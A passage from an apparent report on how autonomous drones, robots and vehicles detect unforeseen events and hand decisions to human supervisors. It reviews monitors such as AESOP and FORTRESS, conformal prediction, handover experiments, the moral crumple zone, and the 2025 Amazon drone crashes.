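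Several recent designs combine the two approaches. *LabGuard* (2026) uses a model to translate written laboratory rules into checks that a computer can run. Each check compares the robot's proposed action with the current state of the laboratory, then allows, modifies or blocks the action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a similar system called RoboGuard. A language model that users cannot influence turns general safety rules into logical constraints for the current scene, and conventional software then adjusts the robot's plan to satisfy them. According to the survey, an omitted hazard or a wrong description of the scene can invalidate the constraints.

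The survey also mentions a planner that can choose "not listed" when none of its candidate actions seems right. Neither the governor nor Ethan has this option. The planner uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps enough candidates to include a correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. That probability is reliable only if the new scene resembles the examples used to calibrate the planner, and an unforeseen event may not resemble them.

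## Software that notices an unusual scene and changes the plan

Another kind of software flags any scene during the flight that differs from examples of ordinary scenes, which the operator stores before the mission. Engineers call this anomaly detection. It suits events that nobody foresaw because it needs only examples of normal scenes, not a list of exceptions. But many unusual scenes are harmless. A survey drone might flag the first red tractor it encounters, even though the tractor is no reason to change the route.

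*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that combines a fast check with a slow one. The fast check compares the current scene with stored ones. If it raises an alarm, a language model runs the slow check to assess whether the difference matters. While the model works, the flight controller keeps the drone within reach of a safe alternative.

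### The score and the threshold

The fast check mostly works on text. An object detector turns the camera picture into short descriptions, such as "drone on the red box". A second program converts these into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The stored scenes have embeddings e₁ to e_N. For a new scene with embedding e, the simplest anomaly score is:

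> s(e) = −max cos(e, eᵢ), taken over all stored scenes i

The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A scene identical to a stored one therefore scores −1, and the score rises as the best match gets worse. Most of the experiments used a version based on the five closest matches.

The researchers scored each stored scene against all the others and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of the scores do not exceed. Any new scene with a higher score counts as an anomaly. Choosing this threshold means accepting false alarms on about 5% of ordinary scenes.

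The researchers tested the check on 18,400 written scenarios for an air taxi. Some required fine distinctions, such as treating a flying bird as normal but a swarming flock as an anomaly. With MPNet, a small embedding model, the check classified 93% of scenes correctly. GPT-4 scored 86% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it answered at once. Newer language models would probably do better, but the check was also much faster. MPNet and the object detector processed almost 19 scenes a second on a computer small enough for a drone, while GPT-4 took about 19 seconds to reason about one.

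The software was less reliable in new surroundings. In a driving simulator, a version that compared pictures directly had a false-alarm rate of 5%, which rose to 57% when the stored scenes came only from other routes, because the software reacted to unfamiliar scenery. The false-alarm rate of the best text version rose to 19%. The text version also depended on accurate descriptions. It was right 94% of the time after the researchers corrected the object detector's mistakes, but at best 70% of the time without the corrections. A survey company that stored scenes from one valley and flew in another could expect both problems.

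### Keeping a safe alternative within reach

A drone flying at 8 metres per second covers 34 metres while it waits 4.3 seconds for an answer, and may pass the last point from which it could reach a safe field. AESOP's flight controller prevents this by planning a route to the destination and, at the same time, routes to recovery regions, which are places such as a field or a car park where the drone could stop safely.

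Let K be the longest time that the language model should need. The controller requires all the available recovery routes to begin with the same commands:

> uᵢ(t) = uⱼ(t) for all recovery routes i and j, during the first K seconds

When the alarm sounds, the drone can start on this shared section before it has a destination. It usually slows down, which keeps more places within reach. The language model's answer is then either to continue the mission or to fly to a recovery region it has chosen. Sinha and colleagues proved that the drone will reach the chosen region by a fixed deadline if at least one recovery route was possible at the start, the drone moves as the controller predicts, and the model's answer arrives within K seconds.

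They tested this in 500 simulated flights with K set to 1.5 seconds. AESOP reached the chosen region every time. A controller that kept recovery routes ready but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that planned a recovery only after the language model's answer arrived succeeded in 15%. This is strong evidence for planning around the delay, but the test measured only whether the drone arrived where the model sent it, not whether the model chose well. In a separate test on written scenarios, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

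The team also flew a real drone, which had to land on a red box on a cluttered floor. An unfamiliar keyboard set off the alarm, but the language model dismissed the alarm and the drone landed as planned. When another drone was on the red box, the aircraft diverted to a blue one. When both boxes were occupied, it flew to a holding area and hovered.

For these flights, the researchers timed 500 requests to the language model and set K at 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of them. The paper leaves to future work what the drone should do about the remaining answers, about 5%, that would arrive late. *Fly0* (2026) describes another drone navigation system, in which the drone responds to a late answer by following its last confirmed target for up to 4 seconds, then hovering. If the service that interprets the scene is unavailable for more than 10 seconds, the drone returns home or lands.

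In AESOP's test on a real drone, the drone sent its queries to a language model on a remote server. A drone that is jammed or under radio silence would have to run the model on board or resort to a fallback at every alarm.

### Fallbacks prepared before the alarm

People chose AESOP's recovery regions by hand, and a region that was safe at planning time may not be safe later. For example, a flat roof chosen as a landing site could catch fire. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system called FORTRESS, which does its slow reasoning during normal flight.

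On the drone, a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, took about 6 seconds to mark possible landing places. Another model took 4 to 16 seconds to list dangers that might arise there, such as high temperature or construction work. The software then set a threshold for each danger by comparing it with descriptions of scenes known to be safe. Because these steps were done before an alarm, the software then needed only about 0.01 seconds to check for danger and 1.3 seconds to plan a route.

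The thresholds let the software react to combinations. In a room under construction, a walking robot treated a person and a ladder as safe when they were separate, but it classified a person standing on a ladder as a risk of "Worker Injury", even though its stored examples included no such scene.

Ganai and colleagues compared this method with asking a language model directly whether each scene was safe. The scores below average the accuracy on dangerous scenes and the accuracy on safe ones, using the best model for each method:

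| Test | FORTRESS | Asking a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenes for a boat | 97% | 83% |
| Written scenes for a car | 90% | 86% |
| Scenes recorded by the walking robot | 90% | 87% |

In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe route to a roof in more than 90% of trials. A planner based on AESOP sometimes chose routes close to a fire engine or a rooftop party, and another that kept its distance from every object it detected often found no route. The advantage was small in the only test with real recordings, so the main benefit is speed.

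FORTRESS needs a separate monitor to detect unusual scenes. Over the village, it could help the drone choose where to go only after the monitor had flagged the procession.

### Monitors from 2026

Several later designs put a language or vision-language model closer to the controls. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) tested a very small one on drones landing near moving people. A landing succeeded if the drone came down within half a metre of its target and never came within a metre of the person. Each percentage below comes from 50 trials:

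| Method | Open field | Urban | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles by distance alone | 34% | 28% | 32% |
| Add the small language model | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| Also retrieve relevant text and restrict the form of the answers | 96% | 74% | 80% |

Adding the language model alone made the landings much worse, because false or badly formed answers disrupted the flight planner. The same model became useful with the two additional measures. Designers therefore have to test the whole system, because a model that reasons well in conversation can still make a drone less safe.

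An operator also sometimes needs more than an alarm about the scene. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* that a car can respond rightly or wrongly to the same odd scene. For example, it should drive past a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, but it should stop for a fire hose lying across the road. Their monitor watches a video that ends before the car's decisive action, predicts what a car should do, and then compares this prediction with what the car did.

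On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor was right 83.0% of the time, against 74.5% for the same model when it judged the video directly. It caught 77% of the inappropriate actions instead of 54%, but raised slightly more false alarms. In a variant of the test, it caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car failed to react to a real hazard. A drone that films a funeral without changing course is making the second kind of mistake, so the monitor's overall accuracy probably overstates how well it would catch such cases.

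The monitor was also slow, with a median delay of 46.9 seconds in the same variant on a data-centre processor. A survey drone at 8 metres per second would fly 375 metres in that time and would probably have passed the procession. The method could still help an operator review the flight afterwards.

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replaces the stored scenes with written constraints. Its model labels recent video "Normal" or "Anomaly" according to whether the scene breaks a constraint. The operator no longer has to collect examples in each new valley, but the list of constraints can again be incomplete.

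None of these results shows that a drone can safely fly over a village without supervision. *WorldVLN* (2026), which presents a drone navigation model, says its results don't show that the model is ready for unsupervised use in public. The model's real flights took place indoors or in fairly enclosed outdoor areas, and the paper recommends human supervision.

### Deciding when to ask for help

AESOP's language model has to choose an answer even if two options seem almost equally good. A robot with a working radio link could ask a person instead, but it needs a rule for when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced an influential rule called KnowNo, short for "Know When You Don't Know". It uses conformal prediction, the statistical method behind the "not listed" planner, to turn a model's past errors into a bound on its future error rate.

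The designers first collect n calibration scenes in which people have marked the right action. For each scene, they calculate how far the model was from certainty about that action. A common measure is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right action. They choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the n results from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this value q. In a new scene, the robot keeps every action a that meets the condition:

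> 1 − p(a) ≤ q

If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks for help.

In an invented example, a survey company has 99 calibration scenes and accepts an error rate of 5%. It takes the 95th result, which is 0.8, so the drone keeps any action the model rates at least 20% likely. Over an empty road, the model gives "continue" 97%, and the drone flies on. Over a crowd, the model gives "continue" 55%, "climb" 30% and "go home" 15%. The drone asks for help because both "continue" and "climb" are above 20%.

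The bound comes from ranking the new scene's result with those of the 99 old scenes. If all 100 scenes come from the same source, the new result is equally likely to have any rank. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, and in those cases the right action is among those the drone keeps.

The argument fails if the new scene comes from a different source. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), which applies the method to robots checked by a vision-language model, says the calibration examples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the test data. A company that calibrated its drone on ordinary working days has no such guarantee on the day a national leader dies. The model might give "continue" 97% over the mourners too, and the drone would not ask. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a weaker form of the requirement, that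 the order of the examples should not matter, is less plausible for a sequence of decisions. A drone's decisions form such a sequence because each turn affects what its camera sees next.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) applies robust conformal prediction to planning. This method allows for some change between calibration and use, but the designer has to decide how much. Allowing for more change usually leaves more possible actions and makes the robot ask for help more often.

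Even when conditions stay the same, the 95% figure is an average over all scenes. If 2 scenes in 1,000 involve a ceremony, the method could leave out the right action in both and still include it in 99.8% of scenes. A company that wanted a bound for ceremonies would have to calibrate on ceremonies, so somebody must already have thought of them. Conformal prediction is therefore better at handling doubt about familiar choices than at detecting unforeseen events.

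### Why most alarms would be false

Like the draft directive's clause about groups of people, a detector of unusual scenes will mostly raise false alarms, because sensitive events are rare. Suppose that a company makes 1,000 survey flights, of which 2 meet a sensitive event such as a funeral. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it raises an alarm on 90% of the flights with such an event. It also raises one on 5% of the other flights. All these numbers are invented. The expected number of alerts is:

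> 0.90 × 2 + 0.05 × 998 = 1.8 + 49.9 ≈ 52

Only about 2 of the 52 alerts are for real sensitive events, so someone who checked them all might reasonably begin to expect each one to be false.

Real detectors can be worse. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a monitor for robots handling objects caught 88% of failures with 11% false alarms. These are good results for tasks that often fail, but they would be poor for events as rare as funerals. A second check by a language model would help, as in AESOP. The table applies these rates to the same 1,000 flights:

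| Detector | Alerts | Real alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector (90% sensitivity, 5% false alarms) | 52 | 1.8 | 1 in 29 |
| Rates of the object-handling monitor (88%, 11%) | 112 | 1.8 | 1 in 63 |
| Invented detector, then a language model with GPT-4's rates in the AESOP test (89%, 10%) | 6.6 | 1.6 | 1 in 4 |

The last row is encouraging, but it depends on GPT-4's rates for dangers to an air taxi also applying to funerals, which nobody has shown. The second check would also reject some real events, so the two stages together would miss about one in five.

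The calculation counts one decision per flight, but AESOP's fast check examines many scenes. If a survey passes over 60 unrelated scenes and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. To keep false alarms to 5% of flights, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,170 scenes. Neighbouring scenes resemble each other, so the real figures would be less extreme, but a company should still ask whether an advertised error rate applies to each scene or to a whole flight.

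The harm from false alarms depends on how the drone responds. If fifty flights each slow down for 4 seconds, they lose just over three minutes in total. If those fifty flights go home instead, the company loses 5% of its work. If they ask for help, the fifty requests take up a person's time and may make that person less careful with the next one. As in the draft directive, the drone should therefore start with a minor response, such as slowing down, and save more disruptive ones for alarms that a second check doesn't rule out.

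### Danger and social meaning

Almost all the tests described so far measure physical danger: whether the drone lands safely, keeps clear of people or avoids a fire. Much of this work considers more than distances. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026), for example, warns that a flat lawn may be crowded with people. But the lawn is unsuitable because the drone might hit them, whatever they are doing. To respond appropriately to a funeral, the software must recognise what the people are doing and why they might not want a drone overhead.

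AESOP could miss a funeral at either stage. If the object detector reports only "people", "road" and "car", the procession will resemble an ordinary market day and may not set off an alarm. If the detector reports a coffin, the fast check would probably flag it. But in the air-taxi test, the researchers asked whether the aircraft could handle the scene as part of its normal operations. It can fly over a coffin without difficulty, so the correct answer to that question is yes, and the aircraft should continue.

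FORTRESS has a similar limitation. Ganai and colleagues list 50 possible problems that a language model produced for a drone over a city. The list includes "Protests or Riots" and "Insect Swarm", but no funeral or other ceremony. The omission is not surprising, because the model was asked what might go wrong for the drone. An operator could also ask what people might object to, as with the robot constitutions, and add the answers to the list. FORTRESS would still respond in the wrong way, because it keeps the drone a fixed distance from each danger, 4 metres in the simulated city. A drone 60 metres above the mourners would be well beyond that distance, but its camera could still record them.

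Researchers have trained software to name events seen from the air. For *ERA* (2020), Mou, Hua and colleagues collected 2,864 five-second aerial videos from YouTube and sorted them into 25 kinds of event. According to *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey of drone research, these include parties, concerts, protests and religious activities. Some funerals might count as religious activities, but a correct label does not determine how the drone should behave. *From Objects to Events* (2025) uses even broader groups, putting conflicts, protest parades and parties into a single category of crowded events.

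No published test appears to examine whether a drone's software can recognise a funeral and change its flight. The closest evidence comes from tests of everyday manners. *EgoNormia* (2025) showed vision-language models videos filmed from a person's viewpoint and asked what that person should do next. The questions covered topics such as privacy, politeness and personal space. The best of the models tested, all of which are now old, scored 54%, against 92% for people.

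A more recent test, *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026), is more relevant because it measures what software does without being reminded of the rule. *NormAct* gave three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) 550 simulated scenes, each with an ordinary task that the model could complete politely or rudely, such as reaching its destination by a crosswalk or by cutting across the road. The models planned a successful way to do the task in 67.4% of trials, but followed the unstated social rule in only 24.7%.

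Reminders helped a great deal, especially when they were specific. The models complied in 43.9% of trials when the instructions named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and in 63.8% when they stated the exact rule. For staying out of private rooms, the exact rule raised compliance from 0.7% to 71.3%. A survey operator might therefore gain something by adding "respect local customs" to a drone's instructions, and more by specifically mentioning funerals. Even when given the exact rule, the models broke it in more than a third of trials, partly because they had more trouble combining it with the task.

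The models seem to have learned many of the rules but failed to recognize when a rule applied. Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a written description of the relevant facts in each scene, without the rule, and its compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1%. General social rules from a database raised it only to 24.5%. If the same is true of drones, a description such as "people walking slowly behind a coffin" would help more than a list of funeral customs.

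On an unsupervised flight, software would have to write that description. The researchers trained a small model to do something similar from the picture and the task. It identified the right rule in 67.3% of scenes, and Gemini 3 Pro then complied in 50.2%. This is an improvement, but the scenes were short, simulated and seen from the ground, and the researchers warn that their rules do not hold in every culture. Newer models may do better, but before relying on one over a village, a company would have to test it on aerial pictures of local ceremonies and have residents judge whether the drone had behaved acceptably.

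## Experiments in handing a decision to a person

When a survey drone has a working radio link, a person could judge whether a procession matters instead of leaving that to the software. Researchers have proposed several designs for this handover and tested some with volunteers, health workers and soldiers. They planned every event in these tests, so nobody faced a true surprise. The results still show how well people decide when a machine suddenly hands them a decision, and whether they feel responsible for the outcome.

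### Who watches for the moral problem

*Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) describes several designs for dividing moral decisions between people and machines, and applies them to surveillance drones. In the simplest, a person watches the machine and takes over when a moral decision is due. The machine does not need to understand morality, but it must be able to stop and resume at any time. The person may lose track if there is too much to follow, or stop paying attention if there is too little to do. If either happens, the machine makes the moral decision by default, because it continues its task.

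In one variation, the person watches only for moral problems, and the machine explains the situation when the person interrupts it. In the paper's medical example, a surgeon stops a robot to repair a complication. The robot then points out that the repair could lower the patient's quality of life more than the patient had said they would accept.

Alternatively, the software can monitor the mission while the person is on standby, perhaps doing unrelated work. When it recognises a morally sensitive situation, it briefs the person, and the two work out the decision together. The 2020 paper lists three weaknesses of this design. The person cannot step in if the software misses a situation, the briefing may bias them, and the handover may take too long.

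The 2023 chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues includes both designs, a pilot who watches the flight and a person on standby whom the software alerts, and adds that a handover must not take the person by surprise. A pilot watching the flights over the village could notice a funeral that no software recognises, but might have to stay alert through 150 flights before seeing one. A person on standby avoids that tedium, but won't be alerted to the funeral if the software mistakes the procession for a market crowd.

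Standby is attractive mainly because it saves the operator work. According to *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, firefighters still steer most of their robots by remote control, but rescue robotics has a strong preference for robots that need less of the operator's attention.

### An experiment with a delivery drone

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested a handover on 274 people recruited online. The participants supervised a simulated delivery drone in ten videos of 40 seconds each. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound announced the handover, and the display highlighted the readings that had caused it, such as a low battery, strong wind or a close obstacle. The video ran for ten more seconds and disappeared. Six actions then appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a named place.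 Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. They then explained their choice in writing and learned whether the drone had crashed.

Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six actions or only from the four, two or one that a simulated AI assistant had not greyed out. In the first nine videos, exactly one action would save the drone, and the assistant always left it available. For the groups with two or four actions, it also left available the wrong actions that people in an earlier study had chosen most often.

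In the tenth video, every action led to a crash. The researchers wanted every participant to experience at least one crash so they could ask about responsibility afterwards.

An earlier report on the same experiment, *Give Me a Choice* by Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), has more detail on speed and accuracy. The approximate figures below follow from its statistical models and leave out the tenth video:

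| Actions available | Correct in the first video | Correct in later videos | Time to choose in later videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Nearly always | Nearly always | 2.9 seconds |
| Two | 48% | 62% | 3.6 seconds |
| Four | 46% | 60% | 3.5 seconds |
| Six | 33% | 61% | 3.6 seconds |

Participants with one available action were significantly more accurate and faster than those with two, four or six. The differences among those three groups were not significant over all nine videos. In the first video, people with two actions did no better than chance, partly because the wrong action was tempting and partly because not answering counted as an error. The improvement in later videos may have come from practice, or some of those videos may have been easier.

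The one-action group did well because the assistant was always right. If it had offered only a wrong action, nobody in that group could have saved the drone. Even so, on these figures an assistant that picked a single action would do better than novices choosing among all six, as long as it was wrong less than about 40% of the time. This is a reason to let good software act by itself in an emergency with one technically correct answer, rather than have a person press the only button. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight when the person adds so little.

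These numbers probably don't apply directly to professional pilots. The participants had little or no experience with drones, but unlike a real supervisor, they had just read about the kinds of emergency they would meet and knew that one was coming within a minute. A supervisor whose last hundred flights were uneventful would probably need longer. Most importantly, the participants' task was to prevent a crash, whereas a decision about mourners has no single correct answer that a researcher can score.

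### Responsibility for a crash that nobody could prevent

After the tenth video, participants rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. Those with one available action felt significantly less responsible than the others. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about it. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible people felt.

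The abstract says that the groups did not differ in how responsible they held the AI or its developer. This matches the results for the developer, but the results section reports a statistically significant effect for the AI, with a difference between the one-action and six-action groups. The paper does not explain the contradiction.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as the person keeps a meaningful choice. Their final video complicates this conclusion, because people with six actions felt more responsible than people with one, even though no action could save the drone. Feeling responsible seems to have depended on having a choice, whether or not the choice could change anything. The researchers warn that designers may be tempted to offer such "pseudo-choices".

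Participants could also reject every action, but they rarely did. The one-action group did so 22 times in about 700 decisions, more often than any other group. The assistant was right in the first nine videos, so rejecting the action in those videos was a mistake.

In the 2024 report by Faas and colleagues, people offered only one action also felt less free to decide and found the work less meaningful, and these differences grew over the ten videos. Somebody who approves a machine's only suggestion for a whole working day might stop paying attention to it, but the videos took less than seven minutes in total, which was too short to test this.

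### Hospital triage with a software partner

Two other experiments used triage, the sorting of patients when there is not enough care for everyone. In both, participants played a doctor in a simulated pandemic. There were too few beds, and patients kept arriving and got worse while they waited for a decision.

Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, recruited seven people with experience in health care. Each of them first sorted 16 patients alone, then worked with software under the designs below, although technical problems kept one person from trying shared work:

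| Design | The software | The person |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Estimates survival chances and recommends care | Decides about every patient |
| Shared work | Handles routine patients and passes on difficult ones | Decides about the difficult ones and can change the division |
| Supervised autonomy | Decides about every patient, using values that the person stated beforehand | Watches, but cannot intervene |

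Under shared work and supervised autonomy, the software gave each patient a score:

> score = severity of symptoms (3, 2 or 1) + adjustments for age, profession, gender and family

Each adjustment was a quarter of a point up or down, or zero if the person had said that the factor should not matter. A score of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, and a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant an ordinary ward. Two favourable adjustments could therefore move a patient with average symptoms into intensive care. If two patients tied for one bed, the shared-work software let the person decide, while the autonomous version gave the bed to whoever came first.

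The software identified a moral dilemma only when two patients' scores tied. If the scores differed by a quarter of a point because one patient had children, the software did not pass the decision to a person, although many doctors would. A drone that asks for help only in listed situations has the same weakness.

The health workers felt most responsible for the patients when the software only advised them, rating their responsibility at 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.2 when they shared the work with it. Under supervised autonomy, they did not feel responsible for the software's decisions, even though it was applying values they had stated themselves and several agreed that it did so faithfully. None of them felt that they were exercising control by stating those values. This is discouraging for prior control, because an operator who has carefully written a drone's instructions may likewise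 feel that they do not control the flight.

The health workers felt in control, but when the advice differed from their first opinion, many took this as a sign to change their decision. The advice came from the choices of ten people without medical expertise, but one health worker attributed it to doctors, saying that "all those other doctors probably know best."

Explanations were meant to prevent this kind of misplaced trust, but participants had too little time to read many of them. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. When participants shared the work with the software, most found it hard to keep an overview because each bed the software filled was one they could no longer use. Two relied on the software and felt they had more time for their own patients.

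Seven interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are, and everyone tried the designs in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have affected the comparison. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the study with 21 people from outside medicine and presented the three designs in random order. They measured control in three ways: how much control participants said they had, how often the team's decisions followed the triage guidelines, and how well the decisions matched each participant's own values.

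The questionnaire answers about control did not differ significantly between the designs, although a reader of the abstract might think they did. But teams followed the guidelines most often when the person and the software divided the patients, and next most often when the software gave advice. When the software decided alone, it did not do significantly better than people working without help. More patients also survived under advice and shared work than under supervised autonomy. People can evidently gain practical control without noticing it, so a designer who relies only on questionnaires may choose the wrong system.

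The comparison with personal values showed nothing because the scores were close to zero in every condition. The researchers think their questions about values were probably unsuitable.

Overall, only 54% of decisions followed the guidelines, largely because there were too few beds to follow them every time. Some participants also departed from the guidelines for good reasons. The guidelines would send a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to intensive care, but these participants chose the ward because they expected the patient to survive there and someone sicker to need the bed later. A handover is meant to bring in this kind of judgment, which depends on the person knowing about more than the case being decided.

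### Control without constant approval

In a virtual-reality trial by van Diggelen and colleagues, soldiers objected to having to approve many of their search robot's actions. In response, the researchers added a requirement for the next version to limit communication between soldier and robot.

In a workshop a week later, the soldiers said that robots should have a supporting role and that people should remain responsible. They also pointed out that missions seldom go to plan and that a robot has to adapt. One suggestion in the chapter is to work out likely deviations beforehand and give the robot instructions for each. That would reduce the number of requests, but the remaining ones would concern deviations nobody had foreseen, so they would be the hardest to answer quickly.

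The soldiers and the health workers seem to disagree. Most of the health workers preferred the design in which they decided about every patient, and they wanted to keep deciding even when they were overloaded. The tasks may explain the difference. Every triage decision mattered to a patient, but much of what a search robot does, such as choosing a path around a chair, makes little difference to anyone. A drone that asked before every turn would be as tiresome as the soldiers feared. If it asked only about people on the ground, most of its questions would be worth answering.

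### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little real control. The metaphor comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the operator protects the organisations that built and deployed the system.

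A handover can easily make a person look responsible for a decision that others shaped. Suppose a survey company's software notices people ahead and gives a supervisor seven seconds to choose between "continue" and "climb". The supervisor sees a blurred crowd and chooses "continue", and the drone films a burial. The company's log records the supervisor's name, the choice and the time, but it may not mention the manager who set the seven-second limit or the engineer who chose the two options.

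*Crisis Governance at the Joints* lists four things a supervisor needs for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The supervisor in this example may have had the last two, but had little of the relevant knowledge and perhaps not enough power. The participants in the tenth drone video could not change the outcome.

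The same report describes a further harm to drone operators, who can feel that they have failed morally even when they broke no rule and nobody holds them responsible. In the drone experiment, participants with a choice of actions had a milder reaction, feeling responsible for a simulated crash that none of them could have prevented.

Better records would help assign blame correctly. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends recording the reasons available to the operator at the time as well as the result, and distinguishing between overload, deliberate wrongdoing and reasonable disagreement about the rules. For a handover, this means storing what the person saw, how long they had and which options they could choose. An investigator could then check whether any of those options would have spared the mourners.

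### How much time a handover needs

Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) cite a NATO research group's view that control requires people to make informed choices "in sufficient time" to influence the system. What counts as sufficient follows from the steps of a handover. The machine has to detect the event and send the information to a person. The person has to understand the situation and decide, and the decision has to get back to the machine. Let A be the available time, from when the event first comes within range of the sensors until the last moment at which a command can still change the outcome. A handover can be useful only if:

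> detection + transmission + understanding + decision < A

Transmission here includes both directions. If an enemy jams the link, transmission never finishes and the condition fails however long the event lasts. If the person is on standby, understanding includes the time they need to leave their other work, and there is a further wait if they are answering someone else's request. A pilot who has watched the whole flight may already understand most of the situation, so watching can be faster than standby when the pilot is paying attention.

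Average times are not enough for planning, because a delay in any step can use up the time for the others. Suppose a designer gives each of the four steps a time limit, and each step independently meets its limit in 95% of cases. All four meet their limits in only about 81% of cases (0.95⁴), so the designer needs some time in reserve.

Enough time to answer does not by itself make a handover useful. The person must also be informed, and at least one option must work. In the later videos of the drone experiment, participants with a choice used only about half of their seven seconds on average, yet about four in ten of their attempts failed. In the tenth video, they could answer promptly and still not save the drone.

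### The procession and the last seconds of an attack

For a drone that flies towards an event, the available time depends on how far ahead it can see. If it first sees the event at distance D, needs a distance s to stop, and flies at speed v, then:

> A = (D − s) / v

A survey drone flying at 60 metres, with a downward camera that sees up to 35 degrees ahead of the vertical, can see 60 × tan 35°, or about 42 metres, ahead. At 8 metres per second it might need 16 metres to stop, which leaves 26 metres, or just over 3 seconds, for a decision. Participants in the drone experiment took about that long to press a button, after ten seconds of warning. A supervisor could not understand the scene and answer before this drone passed over the mourners.

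The drone can gain time by acting before it asks a person to decide. If the software raises the alert within one second and the drone brakes at once, it stops about 18 metres short of where the front of the procession had been. Mourners walking towards it at 1 metre per second would have covered 5 of those metres by then and would be underneath it 13 seconds later. That is close to the time the experiment allowed for the warning and the choice together, so hovering alone gives only just enough time for a decision, even from someone who is already watching.

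Withdrawing works better. If the drone flies 100 metres back along its route, the mourners need almost two minutes to reach it, which gives a person on standby time to put down other work, look at the last few pictures and perhaps telephone somebody in the village. The drone should also stop recording as soon as the alert comes, because the camera records the mourners from the moment they come into view.

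Somebody has to choose such a withdrawal before the flight, and it is sometimes the wrong choice. If the people below were signalling for help, flying away would delay that help. But the person consulted could send the drone back within a minute or two, whereas a drone without a link would have gone home. The operator also has to decide what the drone does if nobody answers. For a survey, going home is usually sensible, since the battery will eventually force the drone to land somewhere.

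This sequence depends on the software detecting a group of people. That is much easier for the software than recognising a funeral, and the supervisor can work out why the people are there. The sequence would also produce many unnecessary requests, so the company would need enough supervisors to answer them.

A weapon diving at its target cannot stop and wait for a decision, as a hovering drone can. Suppose an ambulance pulls up beside the target five seconds before impact. If detection takes one second and transmission another, three seconds remain. In the drone experiment, people needed 2.9 seconds just to press the only available button. A weapon operator would also have to recognise the ambulance and judge what the attack would do to the people in it, and the weapon would still need time to turn away.

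An operator who has watched the approach and has a finger on the abort control may need less time, because they only have to recognise the ambulance and press. Continuous watching is therefore much better than a late request for approval. But no person reacts instantly and a fast aircraft cannot change course in the last few metres, so beyond some point an abort comes too late. A faster link or a clearer display moves that point slightly closer to impact. After it, the people beside the target are protected only by decisions made earlier, such as attacking on an empty stretch of road or having the software turn the weapon away whenever a new vehicle appears.

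## Two civilian fleets surprised in 2025: a crane and a power cut

In the handover experiments, each person looked after one drone or one queue of patients. Companies that run delivery drones or driverless taxis have a few people looking after many machines, and a single unforeseen event can affect several of them within minutes. This happened twice in the United States in late 2025. In October, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane nine minutes apart. In December, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the streets.

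Driverless taxis differ from drones on a planned route, but they also travel with no supervisor on board and hand some decisions to people elsewhere, as a drone with a working radio link could. The power cut shows what can happen to these handovers when much of a fleet needs one at once, which a test with a single drone cannot show.

### Two drones and one crane

Amazon's MK30 weighs about 36 kilograms and carries small parcels along a predefined route. Amazon had flown deliveries from Tolleson, near Phoenix, Arizona, since November 2024, according to Shepardson's *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (2025). The planned route on 1 October 2025 was about 60 metres above the ground, the same height as the imagined village survey.

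The independent site NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Together with the separate record for the other aircraft on NTSB Reports (2025), they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a work site about 2 kilometres from Amazon's depot |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew does its morning rooftop scan and finds no obstruction |
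| 07:30 to 08:00 | The crane's crew puts up the boom |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the depot |
| 09:49:03 | Its recorded data ends about 46 metres short of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves |
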